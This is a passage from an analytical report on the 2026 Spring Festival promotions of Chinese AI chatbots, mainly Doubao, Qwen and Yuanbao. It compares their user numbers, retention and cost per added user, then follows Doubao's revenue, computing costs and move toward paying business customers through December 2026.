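Doubao 2.0 is an even weaker candidate. ByteDance presented it as a model for the "agent era", in which AI carries out long tasks as well as answering questions. The company said the most capable version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then among the leading models, at roughly a tenth of the cost. *节后继续聚焦 AI入口商业化、重磅新游及长青游戏* (方, 2026) lists improvements in reasoning, coding and image understanding, including the best scores in the industry on MathVista and MathVision, two tests that use maths problems with pictures.

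Reuters thought ByteDance had timed the release to avoid another surprise like DeepSeek's in early 2025, and that the new model could help it compete with Qwen. But a better model for complex work would attract users gradually, as they noticed the difference, so it would not explain why Doubao gained tens of millions of users on New Year's Eve and lost most of them soon afterwards. At most, Doubao 2.0 and Seedance 2.0 contributed to the broader rise of about 18 million.

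### The gala, the prizes and New Year's Eve

The gala, the prize draws and New Year's Eve itself could all explain the spike, since their effects would have been strong on 16 February and much weaker on other days.

By then, the cash draw had been paying out mostly small sums for three days, and Doubao had not topped the download chart. Cash may still have brought existing users back to the app, since returning users would not count as downloads. But it probably mattered less than the devices, which ByteDance gave away only during the show. The effect of the devices is almost impossible to separate from that of the gala, because the presenters were inviting viewers to take part in the draws.

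New Year's Eve would have been busy for Doubao even without the gala, because people send greetings that day and Doubao could write them. QuestMobile's and AICPB's figures both show Yuanbao peaking on the same day, although Tencent had no comparable place in the gala. But Tencent launched New Year features in Yuanbao that day, including red-packet covers and festive posts for WeChat, so its peak wasn't due to the date alone either.

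Fang also pointed to the journey home, which brings together different generations who can show one another an app. Diandian found that people over 50 made up a much larger share of Doubao's users than is usual for such apps. That fits both explanations, since grandparents could have learned about Doubao from television or from a grandchild.

Douyin almost certainly helped, but its effect is the hardest to measure. The starting figure of 84 million already includes the steady flow of users from Douyin, so Douyin can explain part of the spike only if ByteDance promoted Doubao more heavily there that evening. The company has not published how many people came that way.

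The best evidence that the broadcast itself had an effect is that the load peaked just after a presenter opened a round of interaction. A general New Year's Eve rush would not explain that timing. But the peak shows only that activity rose, and the same people may have been using Doubao all evening. Hourly user numbers would separate the causes much better, because people drawn by the cash should start to appear at 8 p.m. on 13 February, and those drawn by the gala at 8 p.m. on 16 February.

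## Whether Doubao beat Qwen and Yuanbao

Doubao had more daily users than Qwen or Yuanbao at the holiday's peak by every tracker's count, and people spent longer in it each day. But Qwen added about as many daily users as Doubao from a far smaller base and seemed to keep more of them, though Alibaba was still paying for their orders when analysts judged this. Yuanbao gained fewer users and soon lost most of them.

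### Peak daily users

QuestMobile and AICPB agree that Doubao came first but disagree about second place.

| Users, in millions | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMobile, January daily average | 74.5 (calculated) | 5.7 | 7 (calculated) | Shi and Guo |
| QuestMobile, busiest day | 144.5 (16 February) | 73.5 (7 February) | 40.5 (16 February) | Wallstreetcn |
| QuestMobile, busiest week | 253 | 165 | 56 | Wallstreetcn |
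| QuestMobile, February daily average | 95.8 | 38 | 17.2 | Shi and Guo |
| AICPB, early February | About 25 (calculated) | Under 10 | 20 | Pan and Goh |
| AICPB, busiest day | Over 100 (16 February) | 30 (16 February) | 50 (16 February) | Pan and Goh |

Doubao led Qwen by only about 5 million users on 7 February, the second day of the free milk tea giveaway, according to the summary attached to Caixin Global's article. By the night of the gala, Doubao had almost twice as many users as Qwen had at its peak.

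AICPB's peak for Qwen is less than half of QuestMobile's and comes nine days later. MoonFox's ranking in Nikkei Asia also put Yuanbao second. Alibaba had not published its own daily count by the end of March, according to Michigan Public, so its order numbers are the best check on the two estimates.

Alibaba counted about 120 million orders through Qwen from 6 to 12 February, or 17 million a day. QuestMobile estimated that 14.8 million people took part in the promotion on the first day and 19.7 million on the second, about a quarter of Qwen's users on each day. Those figures fit Alibaba's order count well. If Qwen never had more than 30 million users in a day, as AICPB reports, more than half of them would have had to place an order on an average day that week, assuming one order each. That is possible, since Qwen was giving away tea, but AICPB also puts Qwen's peak use on New Year's Eve,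 when orders had already fallen by more than half, so AICPB probably missed much of the first rush.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of day. QuestMobile's February average implies that Qwen had about 43 million daily users from 8 February to the end of the month. If it had about that many on New Year's Eve, it was roughly level with Yuanbao, which had 40.5 million by QuestMobile's estimate and more than 50 million by Tencent's. Either app could therefore rank second on that day. In QuestMobile's data, Qwen is well ahead of Yuanbao when each app's best day or the whole month is compared.

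Baidu's separate chatbot app peaked at 826,000 daily users, but this understates the campaign's reach because Baidu was mainly promoting the assistant inside its search app. Baidu announced on 10 February that the assistant's monthly users had quadrupled since the giveaway began. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, pointed out that the 202 million monthly users reported for the assistant already used Baidu's search app. QuestMobile's estimates for the search app fell week by week from the start of the year. Baidu seems to have persuaded some of its existing users to try the assistant without attracting many new ones.

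### Growth

Qwen grew faster than Doubao. According to Reuters figures cited by Pekingnology, Qwen went from 7 million daily users to 58 million on 6 February. It reached 73.5 million the next day, more than a tenfold rise in two days, while Doubao's users rose by about 70% in six days.

The number of users added is a fairer comparison than the growth rate, because a small app can multiply its users much more easily than a large one. Qwen added about 66 million users, measured from 5 February. Doubao added 60.5 million between 10 and 16 February, or 70 million compared with its January average, so the two gains were about the same size on the busiest day. Qwen's February average was 32.7 million higher than its January average, and Doubao's was 21.3 million higher. Qwen's giveaway began ten days before the gala, which gave it more time to raise its monthly average.

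Morgan Stanley credited Qwen with a smaller gain of 56.5 million because it counted from a base of "about 17 million" daily users. That base is probably a mistake. Wallstreetcn gives 17 million as Qwen's average *weekly* users in the year up to the holiday, and QuestMobile's daily average for January was only 5.7 million. Those two figures are plausible together, since they imply that the average weekly user opened Qwen on a little over two days a week.

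In AICPB's data, Qwen at least tripled and Doubao quadrupled. These figures don't show which grew faster, because Qwen's starting level was given only as "less than 10 million", so its multiple could be much larger, and AICPB's starting level for Doubao is probably far too low.

### Time spent

Before the holiday, the average Doubao user spent 10.2 minutes a day in the app. In the week of the gala, this fell by 15% to 8.7 minutes. Yuanbao users averaged about 6.5 minutes over the first three weeks of its campaign, down 32% from January. Qwen's average was 6.3 minutes before its giveaway, rose to 7 in the first week and then dropped to 3. These are QuestMobile estimates in Morgan Stanley's review.

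Average time per user tends to fall when many newcomers arrive, even if regular users change nothing, and Qwen had far more newcomers than Doubao in proportion to its size. This could explain why Doubao's average fell less, which Wallstreetcn read as evidence that Doubao had held people's attention. Total time takes the newcomers into account. If Qwen had 43 million daily users at 3 minutes each, the total rose from 36 million minutes a day in January to about 130 million, even though the average halved.

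The same calculation gives a much smaller rise for Doubao. It had about 84 million daily users on 10 February and roughly 102 million on a typical day over the rest of the month, excluding the gala. Multiplying each figure by the minutes per user gives 857 million minutes a day before the gala and 887 million after, an increase of about 4%. If the 84 million regular users had kept up their usual 10.2 minutes, the other 18 million would have averaged less than two minutes each, about enough time to make a greeting. The regular users probably spent less time on it over the holiday, because those who use a chatbot for work or homework had less to do, so the newcomers may have stayed longer than that.

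People still spent about seven times as much time on Doubao as on Qwen. But time spent is a poor measure of an app for ordering things, because an assistant that takes three minutes to order a milk tea is better than one that takes ten.

### Retention while the vouchers lasted

Morgan Stanley ranked Qwen first for retention, Doubao second and Yuanbao last. Pan and Goh report that AICPB also put Qwen first and Yuanbao last, which leaves Doubao in between. In AICPB's data, Qwen still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, 73% of its peak. AICPB attributed Qwen's result to its "practical, everyday use cases" and said that Doubao and Yuanbao "both face user retention challenges after the holiday peak". MoonFox also found that Qwen's decline was relatively modest.

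The free orders are a simpler explanation. Doubao's prize draws ended on 16 February. Yuanbao's cash ran out on the 17th according to Pekingnology, or the 23rd according to Wallstreetcn. Alibaba extended the expiry date of its vouchers from 23 February to 28 February and then to 3 March, so on 21 February a 25-yuan voucher still gave people a reason to open Qwen. When Wallstreetcn published its summary of Morgan Stanley's review, on the day the vouchers expired, nobody could yet know how many people would stay without them. Morgan Stanley warned that the extensions were propping up the numbers.

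Use of Qwen fell even while the vouchers were available. Its weekly users dropped by 23%, from 165 million in the week before the gala to 127 million in the week that began with it. Orders fell from 17 million a day in the first week to about 7 million a day between 12 and 23 February.

The ranking also depends on where the measurement starts. Morgan Stanley described how far each app fell after 16 February, but Qwen had peaked on the 7th in QuestMobile's data, so much of its decline had already happened. Qwen's average for the rest of February was 42% below its peak, while Doubao's typical day after 10 February was 29% below its own. Doubao kept more of its audience because most of them were already using it. But Qwen, with its vouchers, kept more of the users it had added, about 54% compared with about 30% for Doubao. These calculations are rough, and Doubao's include a few days before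 the gala.

No tracker seems to have published a daily series running past 3 March. Shi and Guo, writing at the end of that month, still listed retention as something to watch in the next set of data. The nearest substitute is a monthly count in *AI App半年考* (Du and Luo, 2026), a half-year review for the Beijing News. It puts Qwen at 72 million monthly users in January, 322 million in February, and between 170 and 190 million after the giveaway ended. Qwen kept between 39% and 47% of the monthly users it gained in February. That is a respectable result for a free-drinks promotion, though a monthly user may have opened the app only once, and Alibaba was presumably still advertising it.

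Morgan Stanley found that Doubao's daily users fell noticeably from the peak but settled above their pre-holiday level. Yuanbao's fell almost all the way back to where they had been. According to Diandian Data, Yuanbao's downloads kept declining until about 23 February, while Doubao's took the lead after the gala and kept it. Tencent had added 159 features to Yuanbao in 21 days and counted more than 1 billion AI tasks and 3.6 billion prize-draw entries, but most of the people who took part left when the promotion ended.

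### Cost per added user

Dividing Morgan Stanley's spending estimates by its figures for users added on the busiest day gives the following costs:

- Doubao: at least 1.5 billion yuan for 60.5 million users, or about 25 yuan each
- Yuanbao: 1 billion yuan for 33.5 million users, or about 30 yuan each
- Qwen: at least 5 billion yuan for 56.5 million users, or about 88 yuan each

With Qwen's more likely starting point of 7 million, its cost comes down to 75 yuan. That is still three times Doubao's.

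Doubao's figure is a minimum, because the 1.5 billion yuan covers only the devices. If ByteDance also paid 500 million yuan for its place in the gala and 200 million in cash prizes, both guesses, the cost rises to about 36 yuan per user. But the bank's value for the devices looks too high, and valuing them at 620 million yuan would lower that cost to 22 yuan. These estimates exclude computing power and Doubao's free promotion inside Douyin. ByteDance would have had to spend about 4.5 billion yuan for Doubao to cost as much per user as Qwen.

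A second estimate supports the same conclusion. Diandian Data cites the research firm DataEye, which put spending at 1.5 to 2 billion yuan for Doubao, 1 billion for Yuanbao and 6 billion for Qwen. The article says the total exceeded 10 billion, but the separate figures add up to 9 billion at most. These estimates would make Doubao's cost 25 to 33 yuan per added user and Qwen's about 90.

Doubao and Yuanbao are too close to rank on cost. Using Tencent's reported peak of 50 million users would lower Yuanbao's cost to about 23 yuan, but including advertising beyond the cash giveaway would raise it again.

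Comparing the apps on their busiest day also favors Doubao, because its giveaway was aimed at a single evening. Dividing Morgan Stanley's spending figures by the rise in average daily users from January to February gives a cost per added daily user of at least 70 yuan for Doubao, 98 for Yuanbao and 153 for Qwen. The order is the same, but Qwen's cost is now just over twice Doubao's.

Qwen's spending is uncertain too. Morgan Stanley reached its estimate of 5 billion yuan by multiplying about 200 million orders by 25 yuan, which assumes that every order used a whole voucher and that Alibaba bore the full cost. Unlike ByteDance's spending, the vouchers also sent business to Alibaba's delivery, travel and ticketing services, so some of the money counts as spending on the food-delivery war rather than on attracting chatbot users.

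The cost per user who stays matters more to a company that wants lasting users. If Yuanbao kept one in ten of the 33.5 million daily users it added, each one it kept cost about 300 yuan. If Qwen's 5 billion yuan bought the 98 to 118 million extra monthly users it had after the giveaway, each cost between 42 and 51 yuan. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one counts daily users and the other monthly users, but they suggest Qwen's campaign was less wasteful than its cost per user on the busiest day implies.

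### Orders and the shopping habit

The strongest case for Qwen is that it got people to buy things through an AI app for the first time. More than 130 million had done so by 17 February, and Qwen's users placed about 200 million orders between 6 and 23 February. Nearly half of the orders came from county towns and rural areas. More than 4 million people aged 60 or over placed an order, but they were only about 3% of the buyers. Diandian Data found that Qwen's users were disproportionately aged 24 to 30, and attributed this to the tea.

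China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026) reports that Ant Group, which runs Alipay, said its AI Pay service passed 100 million users during the holiday and handled more than 120 million transactions in February. Some of these transactions were probably Qwen orders, so the AI Pay and Qwen figures are not separate evidence of demand.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Michigan Public that Alibaba sees the AI model as the starting point for everything else people do online. George Chen of the consultancy Asia Group said "history is repeating" and compared the giveaways to the fight between Alibaba's and Tencent's payment apps a decade earlier, which he thinks helped Chinese online shopping grow quickly.

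The order numbers don't yet show that people formed a habit of buying through Qwen. Dividing 200 million orders by 130 million buyers gives about 1.5 orders each, and the true average is lower because the count of buyers stops six days earlier. Each person could collect up to 21 vouchers in the first stage alone, so most people stopped long before they ran out of free drinks. Drinks also dominated sales, with 102 million cups sold. Other categories grew sharply, but the 2,429% rise in tickets for tourist attractions over the previous month means hardly anyone had been buying them through Qwen before.

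A free chatbot is also easy to leave. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver and regular Doubao user, told Michigan Public that he had tried Qwen for the milk tea and "didn't use it again." He is only one user, but his choice is consistent with the low number of orders per person.

Morgan Stanley similarly judged that only Doubao and Qwen had shown they could keep users, and that spending alone would not protect either from competitors. John Choi, an analyst at the investment bank Daiwa, told clients that Chinese users' loyalties were far from settled, and that a company's other services would matter as much as the quality of its model. That favours Alibaba, which can connect Qwen to its shops and payment app, but ByteDance can also connect Doubao to Douyin, its video app.

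Qwen also had a clearer way to earn money from its new users. The Information observed during the holiday that Chinese technology companies had not worked out how to get people to pay for AI services. Alibaba can take a share of what people buy through its chatbot, even if they never pay for the chatbot. Doubao had more users, and they spent more time on it, but each question they asked added to ByteDance's computing bill.

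## Doubao's users and finances, March to December 2026

Doubao kept growing after the holiday and reportedly had more than 200 million daily users by June. But the app earned almost nothing from its users, and ByteDance increasingly sought paying customers.

### Monthly and daily users

In March, Doubao had roughly twice as many monthly users as China's second-largest AI app, according to QuestMobile data cited by the consultancy Sinolytics. Qwen had grown fastest since January. The Beijing News review put Qwen at 170 to 190 million monthly users after the free tea ended, so if Qwen was second, Doubao had roughly 340 to 380 million.

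In September, Doubao had 419 million monthly users, Qwen had 158 million and DeepSeek had 123 million, according to QuestMobile figures in 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026). QuestMobile counted 546 million users of stand-alone AI apps in total, so about three in four used Doubao. Qwen still had more than twice as many users as in January, but only about half as many as in February.

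People also used Doubao far more often than Qwen. The average Doubao user opened it 72 times in September, compared with 38.7 times for Yuanbao and fewer than 20 for Qwen, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Multiplying these averages by each app's number of users gives about 30 billion uses of Doubao that month and at most 3.2 billion of Qwen.

Since June, the average Doubao user's number of uses had fallen by 6.1% and time in the app by 7.8%, while both had risen for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's users now spent slightly longer in the app, averaging 136.7 minutes a month against 132.5 for Doubao's. Less keen newcomers may have pulled Doubao's averages down, as they seem to have done in February. If Doubao's monthly users grew by more than about 9% over the summer, the total time spent on it rose even though the average fell.

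The figure of 200 million daily users comes from the Chinese technology publication LatePost. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* relayed LatePost's June report that the app had passed that level in the first half of the year. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) repeated the number in September but also drew on LatePost, so it is probably not independent confirmation. Neither report attributes the number to a ByteDance announcement.

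A figure of 200 million daily users is still plausible. With 419 million monthly users, it would mean that the average user opened Doubao on about 14 days in the month, roughly five times on each of those days.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* reported in August that traffic from the holiday campaigns "faded almost as quickly as it arrived" and that retention fell far short of expectations. That is a fair description of Yuanbao and of Doubao's one-day peak, but not of Doubao's year, since the app reportedly had far more users on an ordinary day in June than QuestMobile had counted on the night of the gala.

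### How much of the growth came from February

ByteDance insiders had put Doubao's daily users above 100 million in December, so the number roughly doubled in six months. Excluding gala day, daily users rose by only about 18 million in February by QuestMobile's count, or 24 million if ByteDance's count was a third higher.

So even if all of those people stayed, February accounts for at most about a quarter of the 100 million. The real share is probably lower, because some of the 18 million would have come anyway and some must have left.

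Doubao added about 3 million users in four days just before its own giveaway. At that pace, it would have needed 19 weeks, until late June, to add 100 million. Four days are a weak basis for a forecast, and the rivals' promotions may have been drawing attention to chatbots in general. Still, by this estimate, Doubao could have reached 200 million users at about the same time without the gala.

Hongguo, ByteDance's app for free short dramas, did grow that fast. It went from 236 million monthly users in September 2025 to 430 million a year later, according to QuestMobile figures in 财新网's *QuestMobile报告：红果短剧用户量达4.3亿 超越豆包* (2026), and overtook Doubao to become the company's second-largest app after Douyin. Accounts of the gala do not mention a campaign for Hongguo. ByteDance can promote both apps inside Douyin, which had 1.03 billion users by September, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声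 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026).

Better models probably helped too, though their effect is just as hard to isolate. Doubao 2.0 and Seedance 2.0 had been available since February. The next major version, 2.1 Pro, came out on 23 June. That was too late to explain the 200 million LatePost reported that month, but the new version may have contributed to the September total.

The gala could also have had a slower effect that these calculations don't measure. Someone who used Doubao once in February to make a greeting, then forgot about it, might have been easier to win back in May when a relative suggested using it. Testing this would require tracking the people who first used Doubao on gala night, and only ByteDance has that data.

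### Half a fen a day

LatePost reported that Doubao took in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly commission on things people bought through the app. That works out to less than 2 yuan a year for each of its 200 million daily users.

Computing was far more expensive. LatePost estimated that it cost several tens of millions of yuan a day as of May, based on the prices Volcano Engine charges outside customers for the same models, adjusted for Volcano Engine's profit margin and for how people use Doubao. ByteDance's real cost could be lower if, for example, it sends simple questions to smaller models.

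LatePost said in the same report that Seedance, the video model, was earning about $2 billion a year, almost enough to cover Doubao's computing costs. Seedance's revenue works out to about 37 million yuan a day, so a more exact guess is that Doubao's computing cost slightly more than that.

| | Total per day | Per daily user |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Under 1 million yuan | Under 0.5 fen |
| Value of goods bought through Doubao | About 10 million yuan | About 5 fen |
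| Computing, "tens of millions" | 20–90 million yuan | 10–45 fen |
| Computing, from the Seedance comparison | About 37 million yuan | About 18 fen |

Text chat is a small part of the bill. LatePost calculated that someone who chats by text for 15 to 20 minutes a day costs only a few fen. At 3 fen each, 200 million people would cost 6 million yuan a day. Most of the remaining cost must come from heavier work, such as recognising pictures, solving problems step by step, and talking by voice or video, which can cost several times or even tens of times as much as text chat.

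LatePost may have assumed that users spend more time on Doubao than they do. If Doubao had 200 million daily users in September, QuestMobile's figures for that month work out at about nine minutes a day each. However, QuestMobile may miss people who use Doubao on computers. Even half the estimated cost would be many times the revenue.

Seedance could not really have paid for Doubao either, because its own computing took about 3 yuan of every 10 it earned from customers. Revenue of 37 million yuan would have left about 26 million. The revenue figure is also in dispute. A 24 June headline in National Business Daily, listed beside 每日经济新闻's *豆包：新用户可免费领取30天体验套餐* (2026), refers to a denial, presumably from ByteDance, that Seedance had reached $2 billion a year. If Seedance earned less, the estimate of 37 million yuan for Doubao's computing is also less reliable, but the broader range of tens of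 millions does not depend on the revenue figure.

The February campaign cost roughly 25 yuan for each user added on the busiest day. At half a fen of revenue per user a day, ByteDance would need almost 14 years to earn that back, even before the cost of answering the user's questions. At 18 fen per user a day, serving 18 million extra users for a year would cost about 1.2 billion yuan, close to Morgan Stanley's high estimate for all the devices in the prize draw. Newcomers probably used the app less than average and so cost less to serve, but a more successful campaign still meant more spending afterwards.

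Yicai Global saw the same problem across the industry. An ordinary app can serve one more person for almost nothing and show them advertisements, so buying users with cash made sense for companies such as Tencent, which owns WeChat. But each additional chatbot user adds to a company's expenses. Tencent's accounts give some idea of how much. Its adjusted operating profit for the first quarter was 75.6 billion yuan, but would have been 84.4 billion without five new AI products, including Yuanbao. Tencent also ran its giveaway that quarter, so the difference of 8.8 billion yuan may include more than the expense of serving users. ByteDance does not publish comparable accounts for Doubao.

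### The paid version and the shift toward business customers

ByteDance began charging for some uses of Doubao in June. National Business Daily reported in its headlines of 24 June that a paid "professional edition" was available at several price levels. Shortly before, LatePost had reported that ByteDance was preparing a paid version and had doubted that many people would pay for it.

If a subscription cost 50 yuan a month, a price chosen only for illustration, ByteDance would need about 22 million subscribers to cover its computing bill of 37 million yuan a day. That is one in nine of Doubao's daily users, and its main rivals had just been paying people to open their apps. Subscribers would also tend to be heavy users, who cost more than average to serve.

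LatePost also reported that ByteDance began shifting its AI resources from consumer products, such as Doubao, toward products for businesses after senior managers visited the American AI company Anthropic. ByteDance does not seem to have announced this change.

Volcano Engine's figures show why business customers were attractive. Its president, Tan Dai, said on 23 June that daily token use of the Doubao large model had grown more than tenfold in a year, according to 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). It had nearly tripled since late December, while the chatbot's daily users had doubled. Part of the difference probably came from businesses, which pay for the tokens they use, though people may also have been asking Doubao for longer and more complicated things.

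The later staff cuts fit LatePost's account. In September it reported that ByteDance was cutting Doubao's chat strategy and evaluation team from roughly 50 people to about 25. Some were to move to the team responsible for making money from Doubao, or to Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software, and others might lose their jobs. A second team, which trained the model for conversation, was also shrinking. According to TechNode, ByteDance was still improving the chatbot. The first team's reduction is small for an app of this size, so the destinations of the staff are more informative than the number.

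### Doubao Work

ByteDance launched Doubao Work, its main product for paying customers, on 25 August. It is an AI agent, a program that can carry out a task in several steps without instructions for each one. According to Yicai Global, it can break a job into parts, use other software and, with the user's permission, operate a computer. It is closely tied to Feishu, which ByteDance calls Lark abroad. ByteDance also planned to bring the teams behind its coding tool TRAE and its agent-building platform Coze into the Doubao family.

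Tencent and Alibaba were reorganising their office products at about the same time, so Doubao's losses were not the only reason for the change. It was also uncertain whether businesses would pay. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the AI company AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese firms were not yet fully used to paying for software subscriptions and would want proof that an agent cut costs.

On 18 November ByteDance announced that Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from business customers (李, 2026, *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*). Annual recurring revenue is normally what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nobody cancelled, so ByteDance had not yet received most of that money.

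Two billion yuan a year is about 5.5 million a day, more than five times what the chatbot reportedly earned per day in the first half of the year. It would cover only about 15% of the chatbot's estimated computing cost, even without counting the cost of running Doubao Work. It comes to 250 yuan a year per daily user of Doubao Work, compared with less than 2 yuan for the chatbot. *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (李 and 吕, 2026) does not explain whether the total includes businesses that were already paying for Feishu.

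An outside estimate makes the figure of 8 million daily users believable. QuestMobile put Doubao Work at 19.3 million monthly users in October, according to 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). About four in ten of them would then have used it on a given day, which is high but possible for a work tool.

A promotion that rewarded daily use may also have raised the daily count. From 31 October, ByteDance gave new users of Doubao's computer version a free 30-day package and let all users earn credits by checking in each day (8,800 credits for 30 check-ins). It is unclear whether these check-ins counted toward Doubao Work's total.

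Doubao led among chatbots but trailed in office products. In October, QuestMobile estimated 46.7 million monthly users for Alibaba's Qwen Office and 36.7 million for Tencent's WorkBuddy, both well ahead of Doubao Work. The ranking was still unsettled, though. QuestMobile's September estimate for Qwen Office was only 7.9 million, and a sixfold rise in one month suggests that QuestMobile had started counting more of Alibaba's products, in addition to any real growth.

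In November, Doubao Work added workspaces for 21 professional fields, including finance, medicine and education, and a way to import past conversations from ChatGPT and Claude Code, 凤凰网 reported. On 12 November, ByteDance also began offering models from other Chinese companies, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, apparently to keep customers in its product. These models draw on the same user allowance, at a different rate for each model.

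ByteDance was still developing products for consumers. On 24 November the Doubao team opened an invitation-only test of Xiaodou, a personal assistant meant to carry out tasks on its own initiative. TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026) reported that Xiaodou's features would gradually move into the main Doubao app, but that ByteDance had set no dates.

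### Plans for the 2027 gala

*2027羊年央视春晚总导演定了* (王, 2026) reports that on 25 October the state broadcaster named Yu Lei chief director of its next gala, for the fifth year in a row. The announcement covered the creative team, and no AI or red-packet partner was public by early December. This is little evidence about whether ByteDance will return, because the broadcaster revealed the 2026 partnership only 50 days before the show. The next gala is on 5 February 2027, so an announcement on the same schedule would come in mid-December.
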